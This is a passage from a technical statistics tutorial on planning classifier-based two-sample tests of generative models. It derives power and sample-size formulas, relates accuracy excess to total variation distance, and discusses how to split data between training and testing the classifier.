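Lu and colleagues' requirement that the lower confidence bound reach 0.51 illustrates the difference. With about 20,000 test examples, an ordinary test at $\alpha=0.05$ has an 88% chance of detecting a true accuracy of 0.51, but at that accuracy a 95% lower bound reaches 0.51 only 5% of the time. Their rule has 50% power at a true accuracy of about 0.516 and 80% power at about 0.519.

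### How many test examples are needed

To find the test-set size for a chosen power, the tester sets the argument of $\Phi$ in the power formula equal to the quantile $z_{1-\beta}$:

$$\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt n-z_{1-\alpha}/2}{\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}=z_{1-\beta}.$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}/2+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2}}{\varepsilon}\right)^2\approx\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{4\varepsilon^2}.$$

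The approximation replaces $\tfrac14-\varepsilon^2$ with $\tfrac14$. NIST's *Sample sizes required* and the SAS software manual *The POWER Procedure* give the general formula for testing whether a proportion is $p_0$ when it is really $p_1$. Setting $p_0=\tfrac12$ and $p_1=\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ produces the formula above.

For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, the quantiles are 1.645 and 0.842, so

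$$n=\left(\frac{0.8224+0.8416\times0.4975}{0.05}\right)^2=24.82^2\approx 617.$$

| $\varepsilon$ | $\alpha=0.05$, 80% power | $\alpha=0.05$, 95% power | $\alpha=0.01$, 80% power | $\alpha=0.01$, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 153 | 266 | 249 | 388 |
| 0.05 | 617 | 1,077 | 1,001 | 1,571 |
| 0.02 | 3,863 | 6,759 | 6,270 | 9,850 |
| 0.01 | 15,455 | 27,051 | 25,088 | 39,420 |
| 0.001 | 1.55 million | 2.71 million | 2.51 million | 3.94 million |

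These totals include both real and generated examples, so a total of 617 is about 309 of each. They exclude the examples used to train the classifier.

The required test-set size $n$ depends far more on the size of the excess $\varepsilon$ than on the error rates. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples $n$, and reducing it from 0.10 to 0.001 multiplies $n$ by about 10,000. Raising the power from 80% to 95% requires 75% more examples, and tightening $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.01 requires 62% more. At 80% power, a significance level of one in a million requires only about five times as many examples as the customary 0.05, so a tester with plenty of data can use a very strict $\alpha$. A two-sided test, which also rejects when the accuracy is significantly below one half, needs 27% more examples than a one-sided test at $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power. The two-sided test has little use here, because a classifier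 that has learned a real difference should score above one half.

The 80% figure is a convention that Card and colleagues trace to Cohen's work in 1962, and they call a study with less power underpowered. At 80% power, the test has a one-in-five chance of passing a generator whose flaw the classifier can exploit to the stated degree. If missing the flaw would have serious consequences, 95% is a more sensible target.

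The 2016 version of Kim and colleagues' analysis has a power formula that gives larger sizes. It also replaces the variance of a single call with $\tfrac14$, and for a test set with $n/2$ examples from each class it gives the power as $\Phi(\sqrt{2n}\,\varepsilon-z_{1-\alpha})$. The accuracy averages $n$ calls, so its variance is about $1/(4n)$, but the paper uses $1/(2n)$. The first term should be $2\varepsilon\sqrt n$, and a tester who solved the printed formula for $n$ would collect twice as many examples as necessary. The error does not affect the paper's main conclusion, which concerns how power grows with sample size and dimension and ignores constant factors.

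### The smallest excess a given test set can detect

Often the number of real examples is fixed and the tester wants to know what the test could find. Squaring the equation for $z_{1-\beta}$ and solving the resulting quadratic gives the smallest detectable excess:

$$\varepsilon_{\min}=\frac{z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt n+z_{1-\beta}\sqrt{n+z_{1-\beta}^2-z_{1-\alpha}^2}}{2\,(n+z_{1-\beta}^2)}\approx\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta}}{2\sqrt n}.$$

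At $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power the approximation is $1.24/\sqrt n$.

| Test-set size $n$ | Smallest true accuracy detected with 80% power | With 95% power |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62.3% | 66.0% |
| 200 | 58.7% | 61.5% |
| 1,000 | 53.9% | 55.2% |
| 10,000 | 51.2% | 51.6% |
| 100,000 | 50.39% | 50.52% |
| 1,000,000 | 50.12% | 50.16% |

Lopez-Paz and Oquab judged each of their GANs on 10,000 held-out examples. The smallest detectable excess would have been 0.012 if all of those examples had gone into the test set, and 0.018 if half had been used to train the classifier.

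Their benchmark tests achieved high power with much smaller test sets because the differences were large. With 201 test examples, their neural-network classifier distinguished photographs of positive and negative facial expressions in 99.7% of 500 trials at $\alpha=0.01$. By the power formula, that detection rate requires a true accuracy of about 67%. At a true accuracy of 52%, the same test would have detected the difference only about 4% of the time.

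Card and colleagues calculated the smallest detectable difference in accuracy between two models answering the same questions, for several benchmarks of language understanding. For WNLI, which has 147 test questions, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 5.3 percentage points for a comparison to have 80% power, but the papers that claimed improvements reported an average gain of 1.7 points. A tester could do a similar calculation before a classifier test to find out whether there is enough data to answer the question.

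The tester has to choose $\varepsilon$ without using the test result. Card and colleagues warn against *post-hoc power*, which is power calculated from the effect observed in the experiment. In the earlier example with 104 correct calls out of 200, the observed excess is 0.02, and the formula gives a power of 14%. This adds no information beyond the p-value of 0.31. By the normal approximation, an accuracy just at the threshold always has a post-hoc power of 50%, and any lower accuracy has less, so every failure to reject would appear to come from an underpowered test. The table above is more informative because it doesn't depend on the classifier's observed score. With 200 examples, the test had 80% power only against true accuracies of 58.7% or more.

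### Why a rule about overlapping intervals gives a different size

Some researchers plan the test-set size with confidence intervals instead. Hagen and Jackson (2023), in *Synthesis parameter effect detection using quantitative representations and high dimensional distribution distances*, wanted to know how many microscope images of plutonium oxide they needed to detect the effect of a change in the manufacturing process. They drew one 95% interval around chance accuracy and another around the classifier's accuracy, and asked for an $n$ at which the two no longer overlap. With two classes, their formula simplifies to

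$$n=\frac{z^2(1-\varepsilon^2)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad z=1.96,$$

which gives 1,533 examples for $\varepsilon=0.05$, compared with 617 for 80% power.

The discrepancy comes from the interval around chance. Chance accuracy is exactly one half, so only the classifier's score has sampling error, but the rule allows for that error twice. This places the threshold about 3.9 standard errors above chance, where a perfect generator would fail about once in 23,000 tests. The formula then finds the test-set size at which an accuracy of exactly $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ just reaches the threshold, so a classifier with that true accuracy would exceed it only half the time. Neither the extremely strict significance level nor the 50% power was a deliberate choice. With the same 1,533 examples, a test at the ordinary 5% level would have about 99% power.

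For Hagen and Jackson, the difference was small in absolute terms. Their classifier was 88.8% accurate at identifying which of two precipitation temperatures had produced a particle. At that accuracy, the interval rule requires 22 images and the power formula about 8. For a good generator, with an excess near 0.01, the gap would be more than 20,000 examples.

### When to use exact power or simulation

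The normal formula ignores the fact that the number of correct calls is a whole number. To calculate the power exactly, the tester finds the smallest count $k^*$ at which the exact test rejects, then adds up the binomial probabilities from there:

$$1-\beta=\sum_{k=k^*}^{n}\binom nk\left(\tfrac12+\varepsilon\right)^k\left(\tfrac12-\varepsilon\right)^{n-k}.$$

For $\varepsilon=0.10$ the formula gives $n=153$. At that size the exact test rejects when at least 88 calls are correct, and its power is 76% rather than 80%. Power first reaches 80% at 158 examples, but it drops below 80% again at several larger sizes and stays above it only from 169 onwards. NIST recommends adding $1/\varepsilon$ to the calculated size, which here gives 163 examples and an exact power just over 80%.

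Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, compared the normal formula with an exact search for several pairs of proportions. To distinguish 75% from 50% at $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, the formula gave 22 examples and the search gave 23. The largest gap among their one-sided cases was for distinguishing 40% from 35%, where the formula gave 572 and the search gave 584. They recommend searching upwards from a small $n$ and stopping at the first size that reaches the target power.

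The first such size may not be safe if the tester later has to discard or add a few examples. In SAS's airline-delay example, 119 flights give a power of 80.4%, but 122 give only 76.2%, and the power stays above 80% only from 130 flights onward. SAS also notes that the peaks occur at the same sizes whatever the true proportion, because they come from changes in the threshold. A tester can therefore look for a size with a false-alarm rate just under 5% without knowing $\varepsilon$. For instance, 162 examples give a false-alarm rate of 4.9% and a power of 82% against $\varepsilon=0.10$, whereas 164 give 3.6% and 78%.

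Exact calculation matters most for small test sets. A common rule of thumb, which NIST gives as one criterion, allows the normal approximation when $np_0$ and $n(1-p_0)$ are both at least 5. A classifier test meets this rule with only 10 examples. With 10 examples and a true accuracy of 80%, the normal formula gives a power of 62%, but the exact test requires at least 9 correct calls and has a power of 38%. The approximation is also poor at very high accuracies. For a true accuracy of 95%, the formula gives a test-set size of 5, but the exact test needs 8 examples to reach 80% power. A'Hern (2001), in *Sample size tables for exact single-stage phase II designs*, recommends exact tables for small clinical trials because a design based on the normal approximation can lead researchers to accept a treatment even though the confidence interval for its success rate still includes the low rate that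 the trial was supposed to rule out.

By contrast, for $\varepsilon=0.05$ and 617 examples the exact power is 79%, and for smaller $\varepsilon$ the difference between the exact power and the normal approximation is negligible. Uncertainty about $\varepsilon$ then matters much more than the approximation's error.

A tester who wants a guarantee without approximation can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Lu and colleagues apply to held-out accuracy. The chance that the observed accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by $t$ or more is at most $e^{-2nt^2}$, and the same bound holds for a shortfall. Choosing the threshold and the test-set size from these bounds gives $n=(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)})^2/(2\varepsilon^2)$. For $\varepsilon=0.05$, $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, this is 1,800 examples, nearly three times the 617 from the normal formula. When the labels come from coin flips,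 an exact binomial calculation controls the same error rates with far fewer examples.

Simulation is the better method when the number of correct calls isn't binomial, the threshold comes from shuffled labels, or the statistic isn't accuracy. In the procedure Card and colleagues describe, the tester chooses a hypothetical effect and a sample size, generates an artificial dataset with that effect, and runs the planned test on it. The tester repeats this many times and estimates the power as the share of datasets in which the test finds an effect in the right direction. With 10,000 repetitions and a true power of 80%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points.

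Card and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a survey about two dialogue systems. If 65% of the population prefer one system, a sample of 100 people gives a power of over 80%, but a sample of 25 gives only about 30%. In this simple case the simulation only draws numbers from a binomial distribution, so the exact sum gives the same answer. Simulation becomes useful when the simulated datasets can include the complications, such as differences between trainings. To include these differences, the tester first draws an $\varepsilon$ from its assumed spread and then draws the number of correct calls using that $\varepsilon$. If every simulated dataset used the average $\varepsilon$, the simulation would give the same 81% as the formula in the earlier example and would not show the drop to 77%.

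## Translating a generator's error into an accuracy excess

The power formulas require a value for the accuracy excess $\varepsilon$, which a tester does not know before training the classifier. The tester is more likely to know which errors in the generator would matter, such as a missing kind of image or a slightly wrong average. To calculate power, the tester needs to translate the smallest error worth detecting into a value of $\varepsilon$.

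No finite test set is large enough to detect every possible difference, because the required size grows without limit as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero. Aiming to detect every difference would also be pointless because, as Diefenbacher and colleagues note, a generator never matches the real distribution exactly, so any test will find a difference given enough examples.

A general way to state the size of an error is the total variation distance,

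$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A |P(A)-Q(A)|,$$

where $A$ ranges over all events, such as "the bedroom has two windows". If the TV is 0.02, no probability estimated from the generator's output is wrong by more than 2 percentage points, apart from sampling error. The TV is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they never produce the same examples. Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023), in *Minimax optimal testing via classification*, define the two-sample problem this way: the test has to distinguish $P=Q$ from a TV of at least some stated amount.

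### The best possible accuracy

Let $A$ be the set of examples that a classifier calls generated. With balanced classes, half the test examples are generated, and the classifier is right about those with probability $Q(A)$. The other half are real, and it is right about those with probability $1-P(A)$. Its true accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac12 Q(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P(A)\big)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12\big(Q(A)-P(A)\big).$$

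By the definition of TV, $Q(A)-P(A)$ cannot exceed $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. It reaches that value when $A$ contains exactly the examples that are more probable under the generator than under the real data. Adding any other example to this set would increase $P(A)$ at least as much as $Q(A)$, and removing one would lower $Q(A)$ by more than $P(A)$. So

$$\text{best accuracy}=\frac12+\frac{\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)}{2}.$$

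Tao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance*, give the same identity in terms of the lowest possible error rate, which is $\tfrac12-\mathrm{TV}/2$. *Lessons Learned from the Training of GANs on Artificial Datasets* (2020) proves the resulting inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\ge 2\times\text{accuracy}-1$, for any classifier.

The accuracy excess is therefore at most $\mathrm{TV}/2$. Putting this maximum into the approximate sample-size formula gives

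$$n\gtrsim\frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2}{\mathrm{TV}^2}.$$

At $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power the numerator is 6.18, so detecting a TV of 0.1 requires about 620 test examples, and a TV of 0.01 about 62,000, even with the best possible classifier. These figures assume labels assigned by coin flip and the binomial threshold. For some errors, a test that uses the smaller variance of fixed class counts needs far fewer examples (see the derivation in a later section).

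The identity changes when the classes are unequal in size. If a share $w$ of the test examples is real, the best overall accuracy is $\tfrac12+\tfrac12\int|w\,p(x)-(1-w)\,q(x)|\,dx$, where $p$ is the density of the real examples and $q$ that of the generated ones. This formula is a special case of a theorem in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means* (2014). Balanced accuracy averages $Q(A)$ and $1-P(A)$ whatever the class sizes, so its maximum remains $\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}/2$.

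### A shifted mean, a missing mode and an artefact

Suppose that the real data consist of one normally distributed number, and that the generator gets the spread right but the mean too high by $\Delta$ standard deviations. The two bell curves cross halfway between their means, so the best classifier labels everything above that point as generated. It labels generated and real numbers correctly with the same probability, $\Phi(\Delta/2)$, which is therefore the best accuracy. For small shifts $\varepsilon$ is about $0.2\Delta$, because $\Phi$ has a slope of about 0.4 at zero. A shift of $\Delta=0.1$ gives a best accuracy of $\Phi(0.05)=0.52$, so $\varepsilon$ is about 0.02 and the TV about 0.04. For means two standard deviations apart, *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance* (Hore and Barber, 2026) gives a TV of 0.683, which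 corresponds to a best accuracy of 84%.

A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations in each of $d$ independent quantities is equivalent to a single shift of $\Delta=\delta\sqrt d$, so small shifts add up. In *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) shifted every dimension by 0.25 standard deviations and found that classification became easier as they added dimensions, although each dimension on its own looked well matched. By the formula, the best possible accuracy for this shift is 55% with one dimension, 65% with ten and 89% with a hundred.

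A *mode* is a distinct group of examples, such as bedrooms with bunk beds. If a generator never produces a mode that makes up a share $\pi$ of the real data, but produces everything else in the right proportions, the event "belongs to this mode" has probability $\pi$ under $P$ and 0 under $Q$. No event has a larger difference, because the generator produces the remaining examples too often by a total of $\pi$. The TV is therefore $\pi$, and $\varepsilon$ is at most $\pi/2$, which a classifier reaches by labelling the missing mode real and everything else generated. If the generator instead produces the mode in 3% of its output when the real share is 5%, the TV is the difference, 0.02.

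A generator can also produce outputs that never occur in the real data, which is the reverse of missing a mode. If a share $a$ of its outputs has an unmistakable artefact and the rest are faultless, the TV is $a$ and $\varepsilon$ is at most $a/2$. This agrees with the earlier example, in which one generated face in five had a third eye and the classifier's accuracy was 60%. The formula in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (Michel and Näf, 2020) also covers artefacts that are harder to recognize. It gives the TV as $a$ times the TV between the faulty outputs and the real data.

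The table lists the test-set size for several errors at $\alpha=0.05$ and 80% power, assuming the best possible classifier and the binomial threshold.

| Error of the generator | TV | Largest possible $\varepsilon$ | Test examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean off by 0.5 standard deviations | 0.197 | 0.099 | 157 |
| Mean off by 0.1 standard deviations | 0.040 | 0.020 | 3,900 |
| Missing mode with 10% of the real data | 0.10 | 0.05 | 617 |
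| Missing mode with 2% of the real data | 0.02 | 0.01 | 15,500 |
| Artefact in 1% of outputs | 0.01 | 0.005 | 61,800 |
| Artefact in 0.1% of outputs | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 6.2 million |

Accuracy is a poor way to look for rare but obvious faults. If one face in a thousand has a third eye, a person who looks through a few thousand generated faces will probably notice one, while the accuracy test needs millions of faces to detect the fault.

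### Why the size of the excess is not the importance of the error

TV measures how much probability is misplaced, regardless of which examples are affected. A medical-image generator that omits a disease seen in 2% of patients has the same TV as one that adds a visible but harmless border to 2% of its images.

TV also limits only the absolute error in a probability, so the probability of a rare event can be wrong by a large factor while the TV stays small. Pang, Faroughy and colleagues (2025), in *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, illustrate this with an artificial physics problem. Each "signal" or "background" event consists of ten normally distributed numbers, and the means of the two classes differ by one standard deviation in every number. A flawed generator moves each class 0.1 standard deviations further away from the other in every number. Even the best classifier can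 tell generated events from true ones with only 56% accuracy in either class. Suppose a physicist uses the generated data to choose a filter that keeps half the signal. The best such filter lets through about one background event in 1,280 under the true distributions, but one in 13,500 under the generated ones. The physicist would overestimate the filter's performance tenfold, although the two probabilities differ by less than 0.001.

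An error that is almost harmless for a given purpose can also produce a large accuracy excess. Pang and colleagues took simulated jets, which are sprays of particles from high-energy collisions, rounded each particle's momentum and direction to a coarse grid, and then placed the particle at random within its grid cell. A classifier distinguished the altered jets from the originals with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.994 for ordinary jets and 0.971 for jets from top quarks. The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen altered jet a higher score than a randomly chosen original, so 0.5 is chance. An AUC of 0.994 implies an accuracy of at least 94% at the best classification cut-off. Yet the rounding barely changed how well a classifier could tell top jets from ordinary ones, which is a common reason for simulating them.

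Accuracy also can't show which of two generators is better once it reaches 100% for both. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One model's images looked clearly more like the real ones, but a classifier distinguished each model's images from the real ones with 100% accuracy.

Starting from a specific error, such as a missing disease, and calculating its TV is therefore safer than picking a TV that sounds small. If the required test set is impractically large, the tester learns before collecting any data that accuracy on the raw examples is the wrong test for that error.

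### How much of the difference the classifier finds

The largest possible excess assumes a perfect classifier. A trained classifier has a *shortfall* $s$, the best possible accuracy minus its own true accuracy, so

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}-s.$$

The excess that the tester observes also includes sampling error:

$$\hat t-\frac12=\frac{\mathrm{TV}}{2}-s+\text{sampling error}.$$

More test examples reduce the sampling error but not the shortfall, so even a precisely measured accuracy of 51% is compatible with a TV of 0.02 or 0.5.

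The share of the possible accuracy excess that the classifier captures is the important quantity for planning. If it captures half, the test needs about four times as many examples as it would if the classifier captured all of it. When the generator misses a mode that contains 10% of the data, that means about 2,470 examples instead of 617.

A trained classifier can fall well short of the best possible accuracy. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data from a mixture of several. Both densities are known, and the best possible accuracy is 65%, but a neural network scored only about 50% when it had too few training examples or too few internal units. The best classifier would need about 67 test examples for 80% power, while no test set is large enough for a classifier whose true accuracy is 50%. They warn that the test is therefore easy to misuse, because a researcher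 can make a generator look good by putting little effort into the classifier.

A badly chosen classification cut-off can cause much of the shortfall. Michel and Näf simulated an artefact in 1% of one sample, which gives a TV of 0.0097 by their formula. The best classifier would label about 2% of all examples as generated and have an accuracy of 50.5%. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, and tested it on 10,000 examples from each distribution. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labelled almost half of each sample as generated, and its accuracy was 49.9%, with a p-value of 0.65. At a cut-off of 0.7, it labelled only 88 examples as generated, 75 of them correctly. Accuracy rose to 50.3% and the p-value fell to 0.0009, so the forest had learned something about the artefact that the test at 0.5 did not detect.

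Physicists have measured the shortfall on more realistic data by using generators with known densities. In *The Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging*, Geuskens, Gite and colleagues (2024) trained one such generator on top jets and another on ordinary jets, then trained several leading classifiers to tell the two kinds of generated jet apart. With the cut-off set to keep half the top jets, the best classifier let through one ordinary jet in about 550, while the ideal classifier, calculated from the densities, let through one in 3,300. Increasing the training set from one million to ten million jets of each kind helped only a little. The gap is much smaller when measured by accuracy, since both classifiers are right about 75% of the time at this cut-off.

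Pang and colleagues dispute what this result implies about real jets. They found that this type of generator makes the two kinds of jet more separable than they were in its training data, and they suspect that it partly memorizes its training examples, leaving fine detail that neural networks struggle to learn. With a different type of generator, the classifier came within a factor of two of the ideal. The finding that classifiers can miss information still holds, because Geuskens and colleagues calculated the ideal for the same distributions that their classifiers had to separate. But the different results for the two types of generator suggest that the shortfall depends on the type of error. In *The fundamental limit of jet tagging*, Koller and Reyes-González (2026) repeated the comparison for jets from three other particles and found much smaller gaps, some almost zero.

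Pang and colleagues also measured how far a trained classifier falls short of the ideal in a two-sample test. They replaced the original jets with output from a generator of known density and trained a second generator on a rounded version of that output. For ordinary jets, the trained classifier distinguished the two generators' output with an AUC of 0.551, compared with an ideal of 0.564. For top jets, its AUC was 0.558, compared with an ideal of 0.641. The classifier therefore captured about four fifths of the possible improvement over chance for ordinary jets, but only about two fifths for top jets. It is almost impossible to infer this difference from the trained classifier's AUCs alone, since the AUC for top jets was slightly higher.

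Theory also suggests that the shortfall is hardest to avoid when the generator is good. Tao and colleagues prove an upper limit on the expected shortfall for two normal distributions and a suitable classifier. The limit shrinks as the training set grows but is larger when the distributions are closer together. Gerber and colleagues calculate the total number of examples, including training examples, that any test needs to detect a given TV in the worst case. For smooth densities in $d$ dimensions, this number grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{TV}^{2+d/(2b)}$, where $b$ measures the smoothness. With $d=10$ and $b=1$, halving the TV multiplies the number by 128, whereas a perfect classifier needs only four times as many test examples.

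A tester can estimate the shortfall for a particular error by introducing that error into real data. To imitate a missing mode, for example, the tester takes two sets of real examples, deletes the mode from one, and trains the classifier to tell them apart. The classifier's accuracy on held-out examples, minus 1/2, gives a more realistic $\varepsilon$ for the power calculation than $\pi/2$.

### Lower bounds on the total variation distance, but no upper bounds

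The shortfall can't be negative, so a classifier's accuracy can understate the TV but never overstate it, apart from sampling error. A lower confidence bound on the accuracy therefore gives a lower confidence bound on the TV. For the 116 correct calls out of 200, the one-sided 95% lower bound on the true accuracy is $0.58-1.645\times0.0349=0.5226$, so the TV is at least $2\times0.5226-1=0.045$, with 95% confidence. This holds even for a badly trained classifier, provided that the test examples are independent and weren't used in training.

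Michel and Näf give a version of the bound for fixed class counts, which subtracts $z_{1-\alpha}$ standard errors from $\hat t_0+\hat t_1-1$, where $\hat t_0$ and $\hat t_1$ are the accuracies on real and generated examples. In the earlier example, where the classifier labelled 60 of 500 generated examples and 40 of 500 real ones as generated, the bound is $0.04-1.645\times0.0189=0.009$. Such a bound can be far below the true TV. In their simulation of the 1% artefact, a bound that accounts for all cut-offs was 0.0022, less than a quarter of the true value.

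An upper confidence bound on the accuracy gives no upper bound on the TV, because we don't know how far the classifier falls short of the best possible accuracy. Tao and colleagues suggest that the generated data can be considered similar to the real data if no classifier gives a large lower bound on the TV. This is reasonable if the tester has reason to believe that one of the classifiers is close to the best possible, but that reason can't come from the test results.

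Data can bound some quantities on only one side. *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density* (Donoho, 1988) gives the number of peaks in a density as an example. Data can support the claim that a distribution has at least three peaks, but without further assumptions they can't rule out a fourth that is too small to see.

Hore and Barber prove that, for continuous data, any method whose upper bound on the TV is correct with 95% confidence for every pair of distributions must return the useless bound of 1 at least 95% of the time. This holds even when the generator is perfect, and however many examples the tester has.

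Suppose a generator of continuous data is perfect, so that its outputs and the real data share one distribution. Draw two separate lists of a trillion examples each from that distribution, and let $P'$ pick examples at random from one list and $Q'$ from the other. The lists have no example in common, so the TV between $P'$ and $Q'$ is 1. But a tester with a few thousand examples would almost never see the same one twice, and without repeats the data look exactly like data from the perfect generator. A method that correctly gives 1 for $P'$ and $Q'$ must therefore also give 1 for the perfect generator, where the true TV is 0.

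Digital data are discrete, but they usually have too many possible values for this to help. Hore and Barber cite results showing that even distinguishing a TV of 0 from some fixed positive value can take on the order of $K^{2/3}$ examples when there are $K$ possible outcomes. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about $10^{1888}$ possible values.

Upper bounds require either assumptions about the distributions or a less demanding measure of distance. If the tester knows that the only possible error is a shift in the mean of a normal distribution, an upper bound on the shift gives an upper bound on the TV. Hore and Barber instead propose *blurred* TV, which is the TV between the real and generated distributions after the same kind of random noise is added to both. They construct upper bounds on it that hold for all distributions. A tester can then conclude, with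 a stated confidence, that the blurred distributions differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. More noise makes the bound easier to obtain but hides more of the difference. In the example of two normal distributions whose means are two standard deviations apart, noise with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the TV from 0.68 to 0.52. The bounds can also become uninformative in high dimensions, unless the data lie close to a space of much lower dimension.

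## Dividing the data between training and testing the classifier

More training examples reduce the classifier's shortfall, and more test examples reduce the sampling error in its measured accuracy. An example can't serve both purposes, so a tester with a fixed amount of data has to divide it. Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out that the division also depends on the classifier. A simple classifier learns from few examples but misses complicated differences. A flexible one can find more of them but needs more training data, which leaves less for testing.

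Let $N$ be the total number of examples, $n_{\rm tr}$ the size of the training set and $n = N - n_{\rm tr}$ the test-set size. The data enter the power formula almost entirely through $\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Since $\varepsilon$ depends on the training set, the best split is the one that maximizes

$$\varepsilon(n_{\rm tr})\,\sqrt{N-n_{\rm tr}}.$$

The function $\varepsilon(n_{\rm tr})$ is a form of *learning curve*, which shows how a classifier's performance changes with the size of its training set.

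### The best split for a given learning curve

Suppose that the accuracy excess grows as a power of the training-set size, $\varepsilon = C\,n_{\rm tr}^{\,a}$, and that a share $\kappa$ of the data goes to training. The quantity to maximize is then proportional to $\kappa^a\sqrt{1-\kappa}$. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives

$$\frac{a}{\kappa}=\frac{1}{2(1-\kappa)},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \kappa=\frac{2a}{2a+1}.$$

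If the excess grows as the square root of the training-set size ($a=\tfrac12$), half the data should go to training. If it grows more slowly, with $a=\tfrac14$, the best training share is one third. Once the excess has levelled off, $a$ is close to zero and almost all further data should go to testing.

The next table shows how much more data a tester needs with each of three fixed splits than with the best split to reach the same power. For any fixed split, $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ grows as $N^{a+1/2}$, so a split that lowers $\varepsilon\sqrt n$ by a factor of $c$ raises the required $N$ by a factor of $c^{1/(a+1/2)}$.

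| Exponent $a$ | Best training share | Extra data if 20% trains | If 50% trains | If 80% trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 6% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | none | 25% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 5% | 6% | 67% |
| 0.1 | 17% | under 1% | 27% | 153% |
| 0 (levelled off) | close to 0 | 25% | 100% | 400% |

Small departures from the best split reduce power only slightly. *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) reports the same pattern for a different kind of split test, where power varied considerably with the splitting fraction but was close to its maximum over a range of fractions.

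An equal split is a sensible default for a tester who doesn't know the learning curve, because it never requires more than twice as much data as the best split. Splitting $2N$ examples equally puts $N$ in each part, which is at least as many as either part would get from any split of $N$ examples. This argument assumes only that extra training data don't make the classifier worse. Equal splits also have theoretical support from Gerber and colleagues, who divide the data in half and prove that, for several broad families of distributions, tests based on held-out accuracy can come close to the smallest worst-case sample size that any test could achieve, apart from constant factors.

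### Kim and colleagues' result for linear classifiers

Kim and colleagues derived the exact best split for one kind of classifier, Fisher's linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which estimates the mean of each class from the training set and draws a flat boundary between them. They use it to compare two normal distributions in $d$ dimensions that have different means but the same covariance (the same spreads and correlations). Their main result assumes that the tester knows the covariance, that the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of examples, and that the difference between the means shrinks so that even the best possible accuracy approaches one half.

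Their formulas for the signal and the noise in the trained classifier show why an equal split is best here. With equal numbers of real and generated examples, and means that lie $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the accuracy excess is approximately

$$\varepsilon\approx\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2/2}{\sqrt{\Delta^2+4d/n_{\rm tr}}}\right)-\frac12.$$

The term $4d/n_{\rm tr}$ comes from errors in the estimated means, which add up over all the dimensions. When it is much larger than $\Delta^2$, the boundary points in a mostly random direction, and the formula reduces to $\varepsilon\approx 0.1\,\Delta^2\sqrt{n_{\rm tr}/d}$. The excess then grows as the square root of the training-set size, which is the case $a=\tfrac12$. Substituting it into the power formula gives

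$$\text{power}\approx\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}\;\frac{N\Delta^2}{\sqrt{8\pi d}}-z_{1-\alpha}\right).$$

This is their Theorem 6.1 for balanced classes, and it is largest at $\kappa=\tfrac12$. The test can have useful power in this regime even though the classifier's accuracy approaches chance, because the excess over chance shrinks no faster than the noise in the test.

The theorem also implies that an 80/20 split, which *Sample Observed Effects* (2021) calls the most widely used rule of thumb in machine learning, requires 25% more data than an even split. With 80% of the data in the training set, $\sqrt{\kappa(1-\kappa)}$ is 0.4 instead of 0.5. Since the first term in the power formula is proportional to $N$, the tester needs $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$ times as much data. An 80/20 split is reasonable for someone who wants the most accurate classifier and only a rough idea of its accuracy,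 but a two-sample test requires a precise measurement of an accuracy that may be barely above one half.

Kim and colleagues checked the result by simulation, with 200 examples per class in 200 dimensions and 500 repetitions for each setting. The table shows the power of the LDA test at $\alpha=0.05$ for two differences between the means. With a shift of 0.04 standard deviations in every dimension, the best possible accuracy is 61%, and with a shift of 0.066 it is 68%.

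| Training share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power, smaller shift | 15.5% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 22.0% | 22.4% | 20.7% | 17.6% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| Power, larger shift | 43.7% | 61.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 71.5% | 68.6% | 59.8% | 49.9% | 30.1% |

Power peaks at an equal split, but it falls faster when the training set is too large than when it is too small. Theorem 6.1 doesn't predict this asymmetry. Kim and colleagues suggest that the normal approximation fails when either part of the data is very small. But for the larger shift, most of the asymmetry probably arises because the excess is already starting to level off, so extra training examples raise it less than the theorem assumes. The fuller formula for $\varepsilon$ above includes this effect and gives a power of 43% with a training share of 10% and 34% with a share of 90%,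 close to the simulated 44% and 30%.

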